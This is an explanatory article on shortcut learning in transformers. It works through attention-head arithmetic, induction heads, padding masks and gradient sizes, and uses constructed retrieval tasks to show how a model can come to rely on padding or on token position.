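# Shortcut learning in transformers: how a model settles on an imperfect retrieval rule that fits most training examples

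## How a transformer looks up a token, and what training rewards

Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns a rule that gives the right answer on most of its training examples but differs from the rule its designers intended. It happens across machine learning. In transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, one form affects retrieval. The model has to find a particular token in its input and copy it, and it learns to rely on a cue that happens to work in the training data, such as the token's position. The reason involves how the network looks up tokens and how training adjusts that mechanism.

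Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving each possible word a probability. Retrieval is the special case where the correct next word already appears in the input.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In the original 2017 transformer, each list had 512 numbers. A token's embedding is the same wherever it appears in the text, so the model also needs position information. In the simplest scheme that *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes, the model learns a vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. The sum represents both the token and its position,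 and later computations can use either. Training data contain many examples of early positions but fewer of the last ones, so the vectors for late positions may work badly. Other schemes use fixed sine and cosine waves, or include the distance between two tokens directly in the attention computation.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and 96 in the largest GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, and each part reads the current vector at a position and adds its own result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. The feedforward part works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, so any copying from elsewhere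 in the input has to go through an attention head.

### One attention head, step by step

At each position, an attention head computes a weighted summary of information from the available positions. Each layer has several heads running in parallel, eight in the original transformer. The following example shows what one head computes at the fourth position of the input A B C A, in a task where the right continuation is B because B followed A the first time.

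The attention head multiplies the vector at position 4 by a learned matrix, W_Q, to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each position from 1 to 4 by another learned matrix, W_K, to get a key for each. It then takes the dot product of the query with every key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in each list, which keeps long vectors from producing huge numbers. The result is one score per position. For example, if the queries and keys have four entries and the dot products are 0, 6, 2 and 0, the head divides by 2 and gets scores of 0, 3, 1 and 0.

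The softmax function turns these scores into shares. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, here 24.80.

| Position | Token | Score | e to the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A position's attention weight is the fraction of the head's attention it receives, and the weights for each query position always sum to one. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all four scores would change nothing, and a position whose score is 3 higher than another's always gets about twenty times the weight.

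A third matrix, W_V, turns the vector at each position into a value. The head adds up the values in proportion to the attention weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position 4. The model gives each vocabulary token a final score, called a logit, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose that, with this W_V and W_O, reading a token raises its own logit by five times its attention weight. B then gets 4.05, C gets 0.55, and A gets 0.40 from its two copies. If the vocabulary is just A, B and C, and no other part of the model contributes, B's probability is 0.95.

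### Where a head reads and what it writes

Queries and keys determine which positions an attention head reads from, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues show that the query-key and output-value parts are separable, because W_Q and W_K appear only as one product and W_V and W_O only as another. If the attention weights are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input.

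The split limits what a single head can express. If a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its output-value part writes the same thing in both cases. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

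The query-key part can match on content, position, or a mixture, because the vectors it compares contain both. Most heads in those one-layer models copied tokens based on content, but a few relied mainly on position, including one that attended to the current token or the one before it. Either kind of head could have produced the table above, since the score of 3 might come from B's content or from its second position.

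A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect. Because the weights must sum to one, a head has to attend to something even when no token matches. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes use certain tokens, such as a special marker at the start of the text, as a resting position. The value vectors at these tokens are small, so the head writes almost nothing even when it attends to them heavily. For that reason, their diagrams scale each attention weight by the size of the corresponding value vector.

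### The induction head

The query comes from an A, and the token at position 2 is a B. That B is the answer because an A comes right before it, so position 2 can earn its high score by content only if that content includes information about the preceding A.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that uses this. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token before it, so the residual stream at position 2 then holds the equivalent of "B, preceded by A". In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from the "preceded by A" part. Its query at position 4 matches keys that mean "preceded by A", so it attends most to position 2, and its output-value part copies B. The same two heads complete A B … A with B for any tokens A and B.

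In the first layer, a key depends only on the token at its own position and on where that position falls in the sequence, because no head has yet moved information between positions. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot use each other's output. This is why Olsson and colleagues find induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. One-layer models can still handle special cases. Tokenizers often keep " Ralph" whole after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere, and Elhage and colleagues saw heads that attended from a lone "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph". This works because training has stored a relation between those particular tokens.

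One layer can also handle the case where the wanted token is always second. A positional head can read position 2 and copy the token there without comparing tokens.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether their induction heads followed the general rule by running them on a string of random tokens repeated three times. Such a string is unlike ordinary text, so familiar word pairs couldn't help, but the heads still found the right tokens. Olsson and colleagues later made this test part of their definition of an induction head. On repeated random sequences, the head must read from the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that token's probability.

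### Padding and masks

Computers process many sequences at once by packing them into one rectangular array. Because sequences differ in length, padding fills the gaps with a dummy token. Right padding puts the dummy tokens at the end. *Attention Scoring Functions*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example in which "Hello world" needs two of them to match the length of a four-word sentence. Left padding puts them in front, so that the last real token of every sequence is in the last column, where the model will make its next prediction.

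The filler carries no meaning, but like any other token it has an embedding, and therefore a key and a value. An attention mask prevents attention heads from attending to it. Before the softmax, the code replaces the scores at the masked positions with a large negative number (minus one million in the textbook's version), whose exponential is effectively zero. The masked positions therefore get no attention weight and contribute nothing to the gradients during training.

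Language models that work from left to right use a causal mask, which hides all later positions so that the model cannot read the token it has to predict. With right padding, this mask also hides the fillers from every real token, since they all come later. With left padding it hides none of them, so leaving out the padding mask may be harmless with right padding but cause errors with left padding. Left padding also shifts the real tokens. The first word of a short sequence may sit in column 97 of a 100-column array, and it gets the position vector for 97 unless the code starts counting at the first real token.

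Leaving the fillers unmasked can have a large effect. Suppose the four tokens A B C A are at the end of a 100-column array, and the 96 fillers in front each score 0, the same as the two A's. Unmasking the fillers raises the softmax denominator from 24.80 to 120.80. The attention weight of B falls from 0.81 to 0.17, and the fillers together take 0.79. Even if their values are zero, so that they add nothing to the output, the probability of the right answer drops from 0.95 to 0.51. Training can repair this by lowering the fillers' scores or raising B's. It can also make the fillers useful, since their keys and values can be adjusted like those of any other token.

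### What training rewards

Training measures how wrong a language model is with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. In the masked lookup that probability was 0.95, so the loss is 0.05. With unmasked fillers it was 0.51, so the loss is 0.67. The loss approaches zero as the probability approaches one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

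Gradient descent lowers the loss. The matrices start with random entries. For a batch of examples, the computer calculates the average loss and its gradient, which gives, for each matrix entry, the rate at which that loss would change if the entry changed slightly. It then moves each entry a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

The better the model already does on an example, the less that example contributes to a training step. *Softmax Regression*, from the same online textbook, derives the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit as the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. When the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's logit is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, whereas at a probability of 0.10 it is −0.90, ninety times as large. Every other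 gradient in the model, including the one on the attention scores, contains these differences as factors, so an example that the model answers confidently and correctly has almost no influence on the next step.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 95 examples in a batch of 100, and 0.10 on the other five. The average loss is 0.125, and the five failures account for 92 per cent of it and for 83 per cent of the total gradient on the right answers' logits. As long as a rule fails somewhere in the training data, most of the remaining gradient comes from its failures. If the probability were 0.99 on all 100 examples, the average loss would be 0.01 and hardly any gradient would remain.

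The model keeps changing after that point. *Softmax Regression* notes that when a single-layer classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its weights by a constant greater than one lowers the loss further. This moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any decision. Continued training can therefore make the predictions from a model's current rule more confident without bringing the model closer to a different rule.

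The average loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the right answers, not on which position a head read or why. Suppose one model has a working induction head and another has a head that always copies the second token. Both answer B on A B C A and E on D E F D. If every training sequence has four tokens and ends by repeating its first, the two models can have exactly the same loss. On C A B A, the first model answers B and the second answers A, but this difference doesn't affect the loss if the training set contains no such sequence.

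## What counts as a shortcut, and what does not

A head that always copies the second token agrees with an induction head on A B C A but disagrees with it on C A B A. Calling this positional head a shortcut implies that the task has a right rule, and that the head follows a different rule that happens to match the right one on the training data. A definition of a shortcut has to make each part of that claim precise.

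### The definition

The intended rule for a task gives the right answer for every input the task allows. A shortcut is a different rule that agrees with the intended rule on most inputs drawn from the training distribution, but disagrees on at least one allowed input. A rule's coverage is the probability that it agrees with the intended rule on an input drawn from the training distribution, and its conflict cases are the allowed inputs on which the two disagree. A model has learned a shortcut if it gives the shortcut's answers, including the wrong ones.

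Suppose each sequence has three different tokens followed by a fourth that repeats the first or the second. The intended rule is the one an induction head follows, which is to find the earlier copy of the last token and predict the token that came after it. The rule r always predicts the second token. C A B A is a conflict case because the intended rule predicts B and r predicts A. If 95 per cent of the training sequences end by repeating their first token, r has a coverage of 0.95. If all of them do, its coverage is 1. The conflict cases are the same in both situations because they depend on X, not on D.

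The requirement that the model give r's wrong answers matters in practice, because low accuracy alone does not show that the model is following r. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained six-layer transformers to work out nested arithmetic expressions step by step. They planted a cue that matched the answer throughout training but not in the test. With one cue, test accuracy was 0.3 per cent and the model gave the cue's answer 99.3 per cent of the time. With another, accuracy was a similar 1.0 per cent, but the model gave the cue's answer only 79.7 per cent of the time, so about a fifth of its answers followed neither rule. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, also reports how often the model gives the cue's answer, under the name "shortcut rate". Its conflict cases swap the pairs seen in training.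 If task A always appeared with cue A, and task B with cue B, the test puts task A with cue B.

### Full-fit and partial-fit shortcuts

A full-fit shortcut has a coverage of 1, so it leaves no training error to learn from. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the task is to accept strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training set contains every string of up to four symbols. Only two of those strings, 01 and 0011, qualify. A rule that accepts just these two is right on the whole training set, but wrong on 000111 and every longer string of that form. Their definition of a shortcut covers only the full-fit kind, and also requires the shortcut to have a shorter description than the intended rule. That requirement offers a reason why a learner would prefer the shortcut, but the definition above omits it because training may favour a rule for other reasons.

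A partial-fit shortcut has a coverage below 1, and its failures raise the loss. Suppose coverage is 0.95 and the model ignores the last token. It can't tell which sequences are the exceptions, so the best it can do is always give the second token a probability of 0.95 and the third token 0.05. The average loss is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.20, while the intended rule can bring the loss close to zero.

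Whether training can reduce the loss by that 0.20 depends on what the model can detect. At these probabilities, the gradient on the second token's logit is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 on 95 sequences out of a hundred, and 0.95 on the other five. These gradients cancel exactly, so they give no net push to favour the second token more or less on all sequences. The remaining gradient acts on parameters that respond differently to the two kinds of sequence, such as those that compare the last token with the earlier ones.

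A training set is also only a sample from D. A rule with error rate p is right on all of n independent examples with probability (1 − p)^n, a step that Yang and colleagues use in one of their proofs. With coverage of 0.999 and 1,000 training examples, a shortcut has a 37 per cent chance of fitting every example. If it does, it works like a full-fit shortcut for the model trained on that set. More data from D will eventually include a conflict case, unless coverage is exactly 1.

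### Where the term comes from

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described shortcuts as rules that do well on new examples from the training distribution but fail on examples from a different one. They used the term "shortcut learning" to group scattered earlier observations, such as laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart but turned out to be smelling the paint. In their demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the layout changed.

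*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) surveys the problem in language models, mostly ones with fewer than a billion parameters. Some models labeled two sentences as contradictory whenever a word such as "no" or "never" appeared. Others answered questions based on where in the passage the answer usually was, which is close to the positional rule in retrieval.

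*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that the field still had no unified formal definition of shortcut learning. One disagreement is over whether perfect correlations count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects to an earlier definition that excluded them, arguing that a correlation's strength should not decide whether it is spurious. A definition based on conflict cases is consistent with this view, since it includes both shortcuts that fit every training example and shortcuts that fit only some.

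### Memorised examples

A model that memorises its training examples also scores perfectly in training without learning the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish memorisation from shortcut learning by testing the model on new examples from the training distribution, where a shortcut still works but memorised answers don't help.

The distinction between a shortcut and a correct rule is less clear when a model memorises patterns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions. When part of the training data contained fewer than five distinct sentence structures, the models applied the correct grammatical rule to structures they had seen but failed on new ones. Their test scores stayed between those expected from consistently using the correct rule and those expected from consistently using the simpler competing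 rule.

Memorising can also hide a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that very large models may memorise the training examples that a shortcut gets wrong, instead of learning the relevant features. A model that copies the second token and has memorised the 5 per cent of training sequences where this fails makes no training errors, but it is still right on only about 95 per cent of new sequences from D. Coverage therefore refers to what the rule itself gets right on D.

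### Lack of capacity

Some models can't give the right answers with any setting of their weights. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on a symbolic name task. Each sequence presents two names, repeats one of them, and asks for the other. After John Mary John the answer is Mary, and after John Mary Mary it is John. Six names give 60 such sequences, and every training batch contained all of them.

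A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent. A tie is the best the head can do if it treats all names alike and raises each name's logit in proportion to the attention that name receives. To predict Mary in John Mary John, it must give position 2 more attention than positions 1 and 3 together. To predict John in John Mary Mary, it must give position 1 more than positions 2 and 3 together. It cannot do both, so the best compromise is to ignore position 3 and split the attention evenly between the first two. If the head instead lowers the logits of the names it reads, the repeated name falls furthest, but both names end up below the four that never appeared.

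Adding a second head to the same layer brought accuracy to 100 per cent. One head raised the scores of both names, and the other mostly raised the right name's score and lowered the wrong one's, so their effects on the wrong name cancelled out. A model with two layers of one head each did about as well.

The single-head model has not learned a shortcut, because a shortcut works on a large group of inputs and fails on a smaller one, while this model is at chance on every sequence. Limited capacity can still make a shortcut the best rule a model can learn. Such a rule counts as a shortcut because the definition depends only on the model's behavior, whatever caused it.

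### Correct algorithms that look wrong

In the four-token task above, a model could copy the second token unless it equals the last token, and copy the third token in that case. This rule is right on every allowed input, even though it does not work like an induction head. It has no conflict cases, so it is not a shortcut. If the task also allowed A B C D C, where the answer is D, the rule would give B and would then be a shortcut.

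*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "shortcut" for algorithms that are exactly right. It studies simple machines that read one symbol at a time and compute each new state from the previous state and the current symbol. A parity machine, for example, flips between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1. The obvious method takes T steps for T symbols. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it gives all the right states with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T.

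They proved that such solutions exist for every machine with finitely many states. A transformer can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on, taking seven rounds for 100 symbols. For a large class of machines, which they call solvable, the number of layers need not grow with T. Parity needs only one layer, since attention can add up the 1s and the feedforward part can determine whether the total is odd or even. For the remaining machines, they proved that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size works at every length, unless two classes of computation called TC0 and NC1 turn out to be the same.

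These proofs show that the solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test that, Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 16 layers to simulate 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences, though training was unstable. The researchers did not claim that the networks had found the constructions in the proofs, although some attention patterns matched one of them.

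The learned solutions were brittle. On parity, accuracy dropped when the share of 1s moved away from the one half used in training, and sharply on longer sequences. Recurrent networks stayed perfectly accurate in both tests, as did transformers trained to write down each intermediate state. The other transformers probably failed because they counted the 1s and had learned which counts are even only for counts they had seen. In 100 fair coin flips, the chance of fewer than 30 or more than 70 heads is about 3 in 100,000, so training contains almost no examples with such counts.

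Counting the 1s and checking whether the total is even is a correct algorithm with no conflict cases, but using an incomplete table of even numbers for the check creates conflict cases at the rare counts. Liu and colleagues likewise say that a partly learned shortcut in their sense can become a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues.

Models that track state correctly may do so in different ways. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined models trained to follow a series of permutations. Some behaved as one theoretical algorithm predicts, and some as another. The tests could rule out algorithms but could not prove that a model was using a particular one.

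### Noise in the labels

If 5 per cent of the answers in a retrieval dataset were random typing errors, a perfect induction head would miss those 5 per cent. Its training accuracy would match that of a positional rule with a coverage of 0.95, but only the induction head's errors would disappear if someone corrected the labels.

Noise can also make a shortcut more attractive than the intended rule. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analysed a linear classifier with two inputs. One is the intended signal, which matches the label equally often everywhere. The other is a cue whose reliability changes from one group of data to the next. When the intended signal was perfect, the classifier gave the cue some weight but never enough to cause an error. When the signal was noisy, the classifier followed the cue as soon as the cue matched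 the training labels more often than the signal did. One of Li's settings gives these accuracies:

| Rule | Training data | Test group 1 | Test group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the intended signal | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Follow the cue | 90% | 85% | 35% |

When labels are noisy, a rule's agreement with the labels, which training rewards, can differ from its coverage, which measures agreement with the intended rule. In Li's model, the cue matches the labels on 90 per cent of the training data, compared with 77.5 per cent for the signal. The cue and the signal err independently, so they agree with each other on only 72 per cent. Synthetic retrieval tasks usually avoid this complication because a program computes every answer from the intended rule.

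### A correct rule, carried out unreliably

A model can use the correct retrieval rule and still give a wrong answer. In the earlier example with unmasked fillers, B had the highest score of any position but a final probability of only 0.51, so a little more interference would have caused an error. Occasional errors on flip-flop tasks, in which a model has to recall the last bit it stored, could likewise come from either a shortcut or a correct rule that sometimes fails.

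A shortcut is hard to define in purely mathematical terms, because any model with fixed weights computes some function of its input. If any function counted as a rule, every model with good but imperfect accuracy would have learned a shortcut. So r has to be a rule that someone can state without listing the model's errors, and it has to predict which wrong answers the model gives. For example, "copy the second token" predicts A on C A B A. When attention is just too diffuse, the wrong answer is whichever token happens to score highest, and no simple rule predicts it. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since errors that seem random may turn out to have a pattern.

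### Conflict cases that never occur in use

Suppose a model copies the second token, and every sequence it receives ends by repeating its first token. Whether this positional rule is a shortcut depends on why the model never receives other sequences. If the software that builds the inputs rules them out, they are not in X, and the rule is a correct algorithm that takes little compute. If the task allows them but nobody has sent one, the rule is a shortcut that has not yet caused an error. That can change quickly, as in Li's example, where the cue that beat the intended signal in the first test group does worse than a coin flip in the second.

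*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes deployment in its definition of a shortcut. The spurious part of the input must add information about the answer, beyond what the core part provides, during training but not in deployment. This suits problems in which even the right features leave some uncertainty. It gives an odd result in noise-free retrieval, where the intended cue already determines the answer completely. No other cue can add information, so a head that always copies the second token would not count as a shortcut, however badly it failed in deployment.

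Causation also doesn't determine whether a correlation is a shortcut. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that the brightness of the night and the range of the tides both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness. In statistics this correlation is spurious, but it is stable and useful.

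### Who decides which rule was intended

Sometimes two sensible rules fit the training data equally well. In the question task that Qin and colleagues used, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get every training question right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

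All the models scored 100 per cent on new questions of the training kind. How they handled the test sentences depended on a second task in the training data, repeating statements word for word. All 50 runs failed to learn the main-clause rule when none of those statements had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Most runs learned it when all of the statements had one. With mixed data, runs that differed only in their random starting point could end at 0 or at 100 per cent on the test sentences. In other runs, test accuracy kept rising and falling while accuracy on the training kind of question stayed perfect. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 80 runs per setting on the same task to study this split between the two outcomes.

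The first-auxiliary rule is a shortcut because of English grammar and the researchers' decision to teach English, not because of anything in the training questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with photographs of birds. The background is a spurious cue if the task is to recognise land birds and water birds by their appearance, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is the relevant cue and the bird's appearance is spurious.

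Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang examined why researchers object to particular correlations in 287 papers. In 44 per cent of papers, the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, in 36 per cent that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28 per cent that it does harm, and in 18 per cent that a human would not use it. Only 4 per cent relied on causation. Some papers gave several reasons. Bell and Wang add that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which new data they mean. This is a serious omission because no rule generalises to every possible distribution.

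In a synthetic retrieval task, the designer can remove most of this doubt, but only by specifying both which inputs are allowed and how to compute the answers. For example, the rules "copy what followed the earlier A", "copy the second token" and "copy the token two places before the end" all give B on the sequence A B C A. They give B, B and C respectively on A B C D A, and B, A and A on C A B A. A designer who has described only four-token sequences that end with their first token has not yet chosen between these rules, and so has no grounds for calling any of them a shortcut.

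## How a head comes to rely on padding: two worked tasks

The padding mask is easy to leave out by mistake. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* that omitting one argument in Hugging Face's widely used transformers library makes the model treat padding as real input. They put up to 128 unmasked padding tokens in front of prompts for ten language models. Llama-2-7B still answered "Are you a human?" sensibly with four padding tokens, but it returned nothing with eight and produced gibberish with 16. The padding hardly affected the Gemma models.

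Language models normally train with padding masked, so the fillers in that experiment were unfamiliar input. A model can learn to rely on padding only if the fillers are visible during training.

### Trained models that use padding

The closest documented case comes from text-to-image systems, in which a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors and a second network draws an image from them. The second network also receives the vectors at the padding positions after the prompt. To test which positions mattered, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, replaced either the prompt's vectors or the padding's vectors with vectors from an all-padding input, and generated 5,000 images each way. The table gives the distance from the images that the full prompt produced, measured by KID, where lower means more similar.

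| Model | Text encoder | Prompt positions only | Padding positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-UNet | trained on the image task | 7.37 | 0.48 |
| LDM | trained on the image task | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| FLUX | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |

LLaMA-UNet's images matched the prompt more closely when they were generated from the padding than from the prompt's words. Its encoder had moved the prompt's meaning into the padding, mostly into the first tokens. Images generated from the first fifth of the padding scored 0.30 for how well they fit the prompt, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third. The frozen encoders, which had never been trained on the image task, put nothing useful in the padding.

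This shows that training can turn padding into a place to store and read information, but generating an image differs from a lookup, which has one correct token. The two tasks below are constructed examples, with numbers calculated rather than measured in training runs.

### Task one: return the last real token

Each sequence has between 1 and 20 real tokens, with every length equally likely, and padding fills the rest of the first 20 positions. Position 21 holds a query token, where the model must output the last real token, so the answer for C A B is B. The causal mask lets the query attend to the padding here, because the padding comes before it.

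Reading the last real token directly is hard because its key can't mark it as the last one. Under a causal mask, no position has information about what follows. One solution is to give padding a very low score and make each real token score higher than the one before it. If each score is 3 units higher than the previous one, the last real token gets at least 95 per cent of the weight, but the scores of 20 real tokens then have to span 57 units.

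Using the padding is simpler. A previous-token head in an early layer copies each token one place to the right, so position 4 of the example holds the equivalent of "padding, preceded by B". Suppose a later head adds 8 to a position's score if it holds padding, and subtracts 8 if the token before it is padding. The first padding token scores 8, while the later padding tokens and all the real tokens score 0. The first padding token therefore gets over 99 per cent of the attention weight, and the head copies the "preceded by" part, which is B.

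The model makes no prediction at position 4, so there is no loss there. The early head still learns to store B at that position, because the loss at position 21 depends on what position 4 holds and its gradient flows back through the attention. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, isolated this effect by training some models with that backward flow cut off. Their task sometimes required a sum of quantities that the model could best compute at ten earlier positions, although the quantities were of no use at those positions. Only the models trained normally learned to compute them in advance.

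The padding rule fails only on full-length sequences, which are 5 per cent of the data, so its coverage is 0.95. Full-length sequences have no padding, so every score is 0 and each of the 21 positions gets a weight of 0.048. If the vocabulary is 26 letters and reading a token with full weight adds 8 to its logit, the right answer has a probability of 0.99 in shorter sequences and about 0.04 in a full-length sequence of 20 different letters. The gradient on the right answer's logit in that full-length sequence is −0.96, about a hundred times as large as in shorter sequences.

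This error is also easy to repair. In a full-length sequence, the early head has copied token 20 to position 21, the query's own position. If the later head also learns to attend to that position when a real token comes just before the query, the model is right at every length. The repaired rule looks odd, but it has no conflict cases, so it is not a shortcut. The repair matters when the model is deployed, because software that sends one sequence at a time doesn't need to pad it. Without padding, the query would directly follow the last real token, and the unrepaired rule would fail on every input.

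### How often the failures appear

A batch of 64 contains 3.2 full-length sequences on average, and 96 per cent of batches contain at least one. If such sequences made up only 0.1 per cent of the data, 6.2 per cent of batches would contain one, so most training steps would provide no information about the failure.

When full-length sequences are rarer, their contribution to the average gradient shrinks proportionally but doesn't disappear. If they make up 0.1 per cent of examples and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on all the others, they supply about 9 per cent of the total gradient on the right answers' logits. When that probability reaches 0.9999, they supply about 91 per cent, because the other examples now contribute very little.

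Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests that models can learn to prepare quantities that are rarely needed. When only 1 per cent of positions required these quantities, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096 and the restricted model's was 1.10, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. However, each sequence had 64 positions, so about 47 per cent of sequences included at least one that needed the quantities, which is much more frequent than one batch in 16.

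### Task two: a default answer

In the second task, each sequence lists keys with their values, and the query names one key. The answer is the value paired with that key, or NONE if the key is absent. There are ten equally likely values, and NONE is the correct answer in 95 per cent of sequences. Every sequence contains some unmasked padding, which has the same embedding wherever it appears, so it is well suited to writing a constant. In this example, the padding's value vector writes NONE.

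A correct model could also use padding this way. It would give padding a high score and a matching key a higher one, so that it reads padding only when nothing matches. The shortcut is to read padding whether or not the key is there. The two rules give the same answer on 95 per cent of sequences.

A model that always makes the same prediction does best by giving NONE a probability of 0.95 and each value 0.005.

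| Probability of NONE | Probability of each value | Loss when NONE is right | Loss when a value is right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 5.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9.2 | 0.46 |

Greater confidence in NONE would lower the loss slightly on the majority of examples but raise it much more on the rest, so training keeps NONE's probability near 0.95. Training doesn't limit attention in the same way. A head can put 99.7 per cent of its weight on padding while the output stays well calibrated, with NONE at about 0.95, if padding's value vector raises NONE's logit by 5.25.

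### The gradient on an attention score

Whether training can leave this state depends on the gradient that reaches the score of the right token. Let s_j be the score of position j and a_j its attention weight. Let v_j be the position's value vector multiplied by W_O, which is what the position would add to the residual stream if it had all the weight. The head's output o is the sum of a_k v_k over all positions k. Let L be the loss and g its gradient with respect to o.

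Because the weights sum to one, raising s_j takes weight from every other position. The weight a_j rises at the rate a_j(1 − a_j), and each other weight a_k falls at the rate a_j a_k. Adding up the effects on the output gives a change of a_j v_j minus a_j times the sum of all a_k v_k, which is a_j(v_j − o). The dot product with g turns this into a change in the loss:

∂L/∂s_j = a_j g·(v_j − o)

Gradient descent therefore raises a score when shifting the output towards v_j would lower the loss. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same formula and describe v_j − o, weighted by g, as an advantage over the head's current average. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that a standard reinforcement learning method has the same form, making a choice more likely when its reward is above average.

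The factor a_j also multiplies the gradient on the position's value vector. Agarwal and colleagues show how this produces a feedback loop, in which a useful value gets more weight and the extra weight makes training adapt that value faster. In task two, when all scores are still equal, 95 per cent of sequences push the output towards NONE. Padding appears in all of them, while any particular key or value appears in only some. Padding's value vector can therefore become a good source of NONE early. This raises padding's score, which speeds up the training of its value vector.

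### How padding's lead weakens the signal

Suppose a head reads ten positions, of which one is padding, one holds the right value, and the other eight write nothing. If all ten scores are equal, the right value's weight a_j is 0.1. If the padding's score is 8 higher than each of the others, a_j falls to 1/(e^8 + 9), or about 0.0003, which is about 300 times smaller.

The rest of the formula partly offsets this, because the model's error on these sequences is now larger. If the right value would raise its own logit by 5.25, as padding does for NONE, the full gradient shrinks about 120-fold. The table compares this gradient with the one on position 21 in task one, where the padding rule fails because the sequence is full-length.

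| Situation | Attention weight a_j | g·(v_j − o) | Gradient on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task two, equal scores | 0.1 | −4.2 | −0.42 |
| Task two, padding leads by 8 | 0.0003 | −10.2 | −0.0034 |
| Task one, full-length sequence | 0.048 | −7.6 | −0.36 |

Both rules fail on 5 per cent of their training examples, but the failures in task one produce a training signal about a hundred times stronger. The failing examples in task one contain no padding to take attention weight away from the other positions. In task two, padding is present in exactly the sequences where the model should ignore it. How fast training corrects a shortcut therefore depends on more than how often the shortcut fails.

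The small gradient slows learning but doesn't stop it. Each one-unit rise in the right value's score multiplies its weight by about 2.7, so the next rise is faster. If gradient descent changed only this score, and g·(v_j − o) stayed constant, going from 0 to 1 would take 63 per cent of the time needed to go from 0 to 8. The loss would barely change for a long while and then drop quickly.

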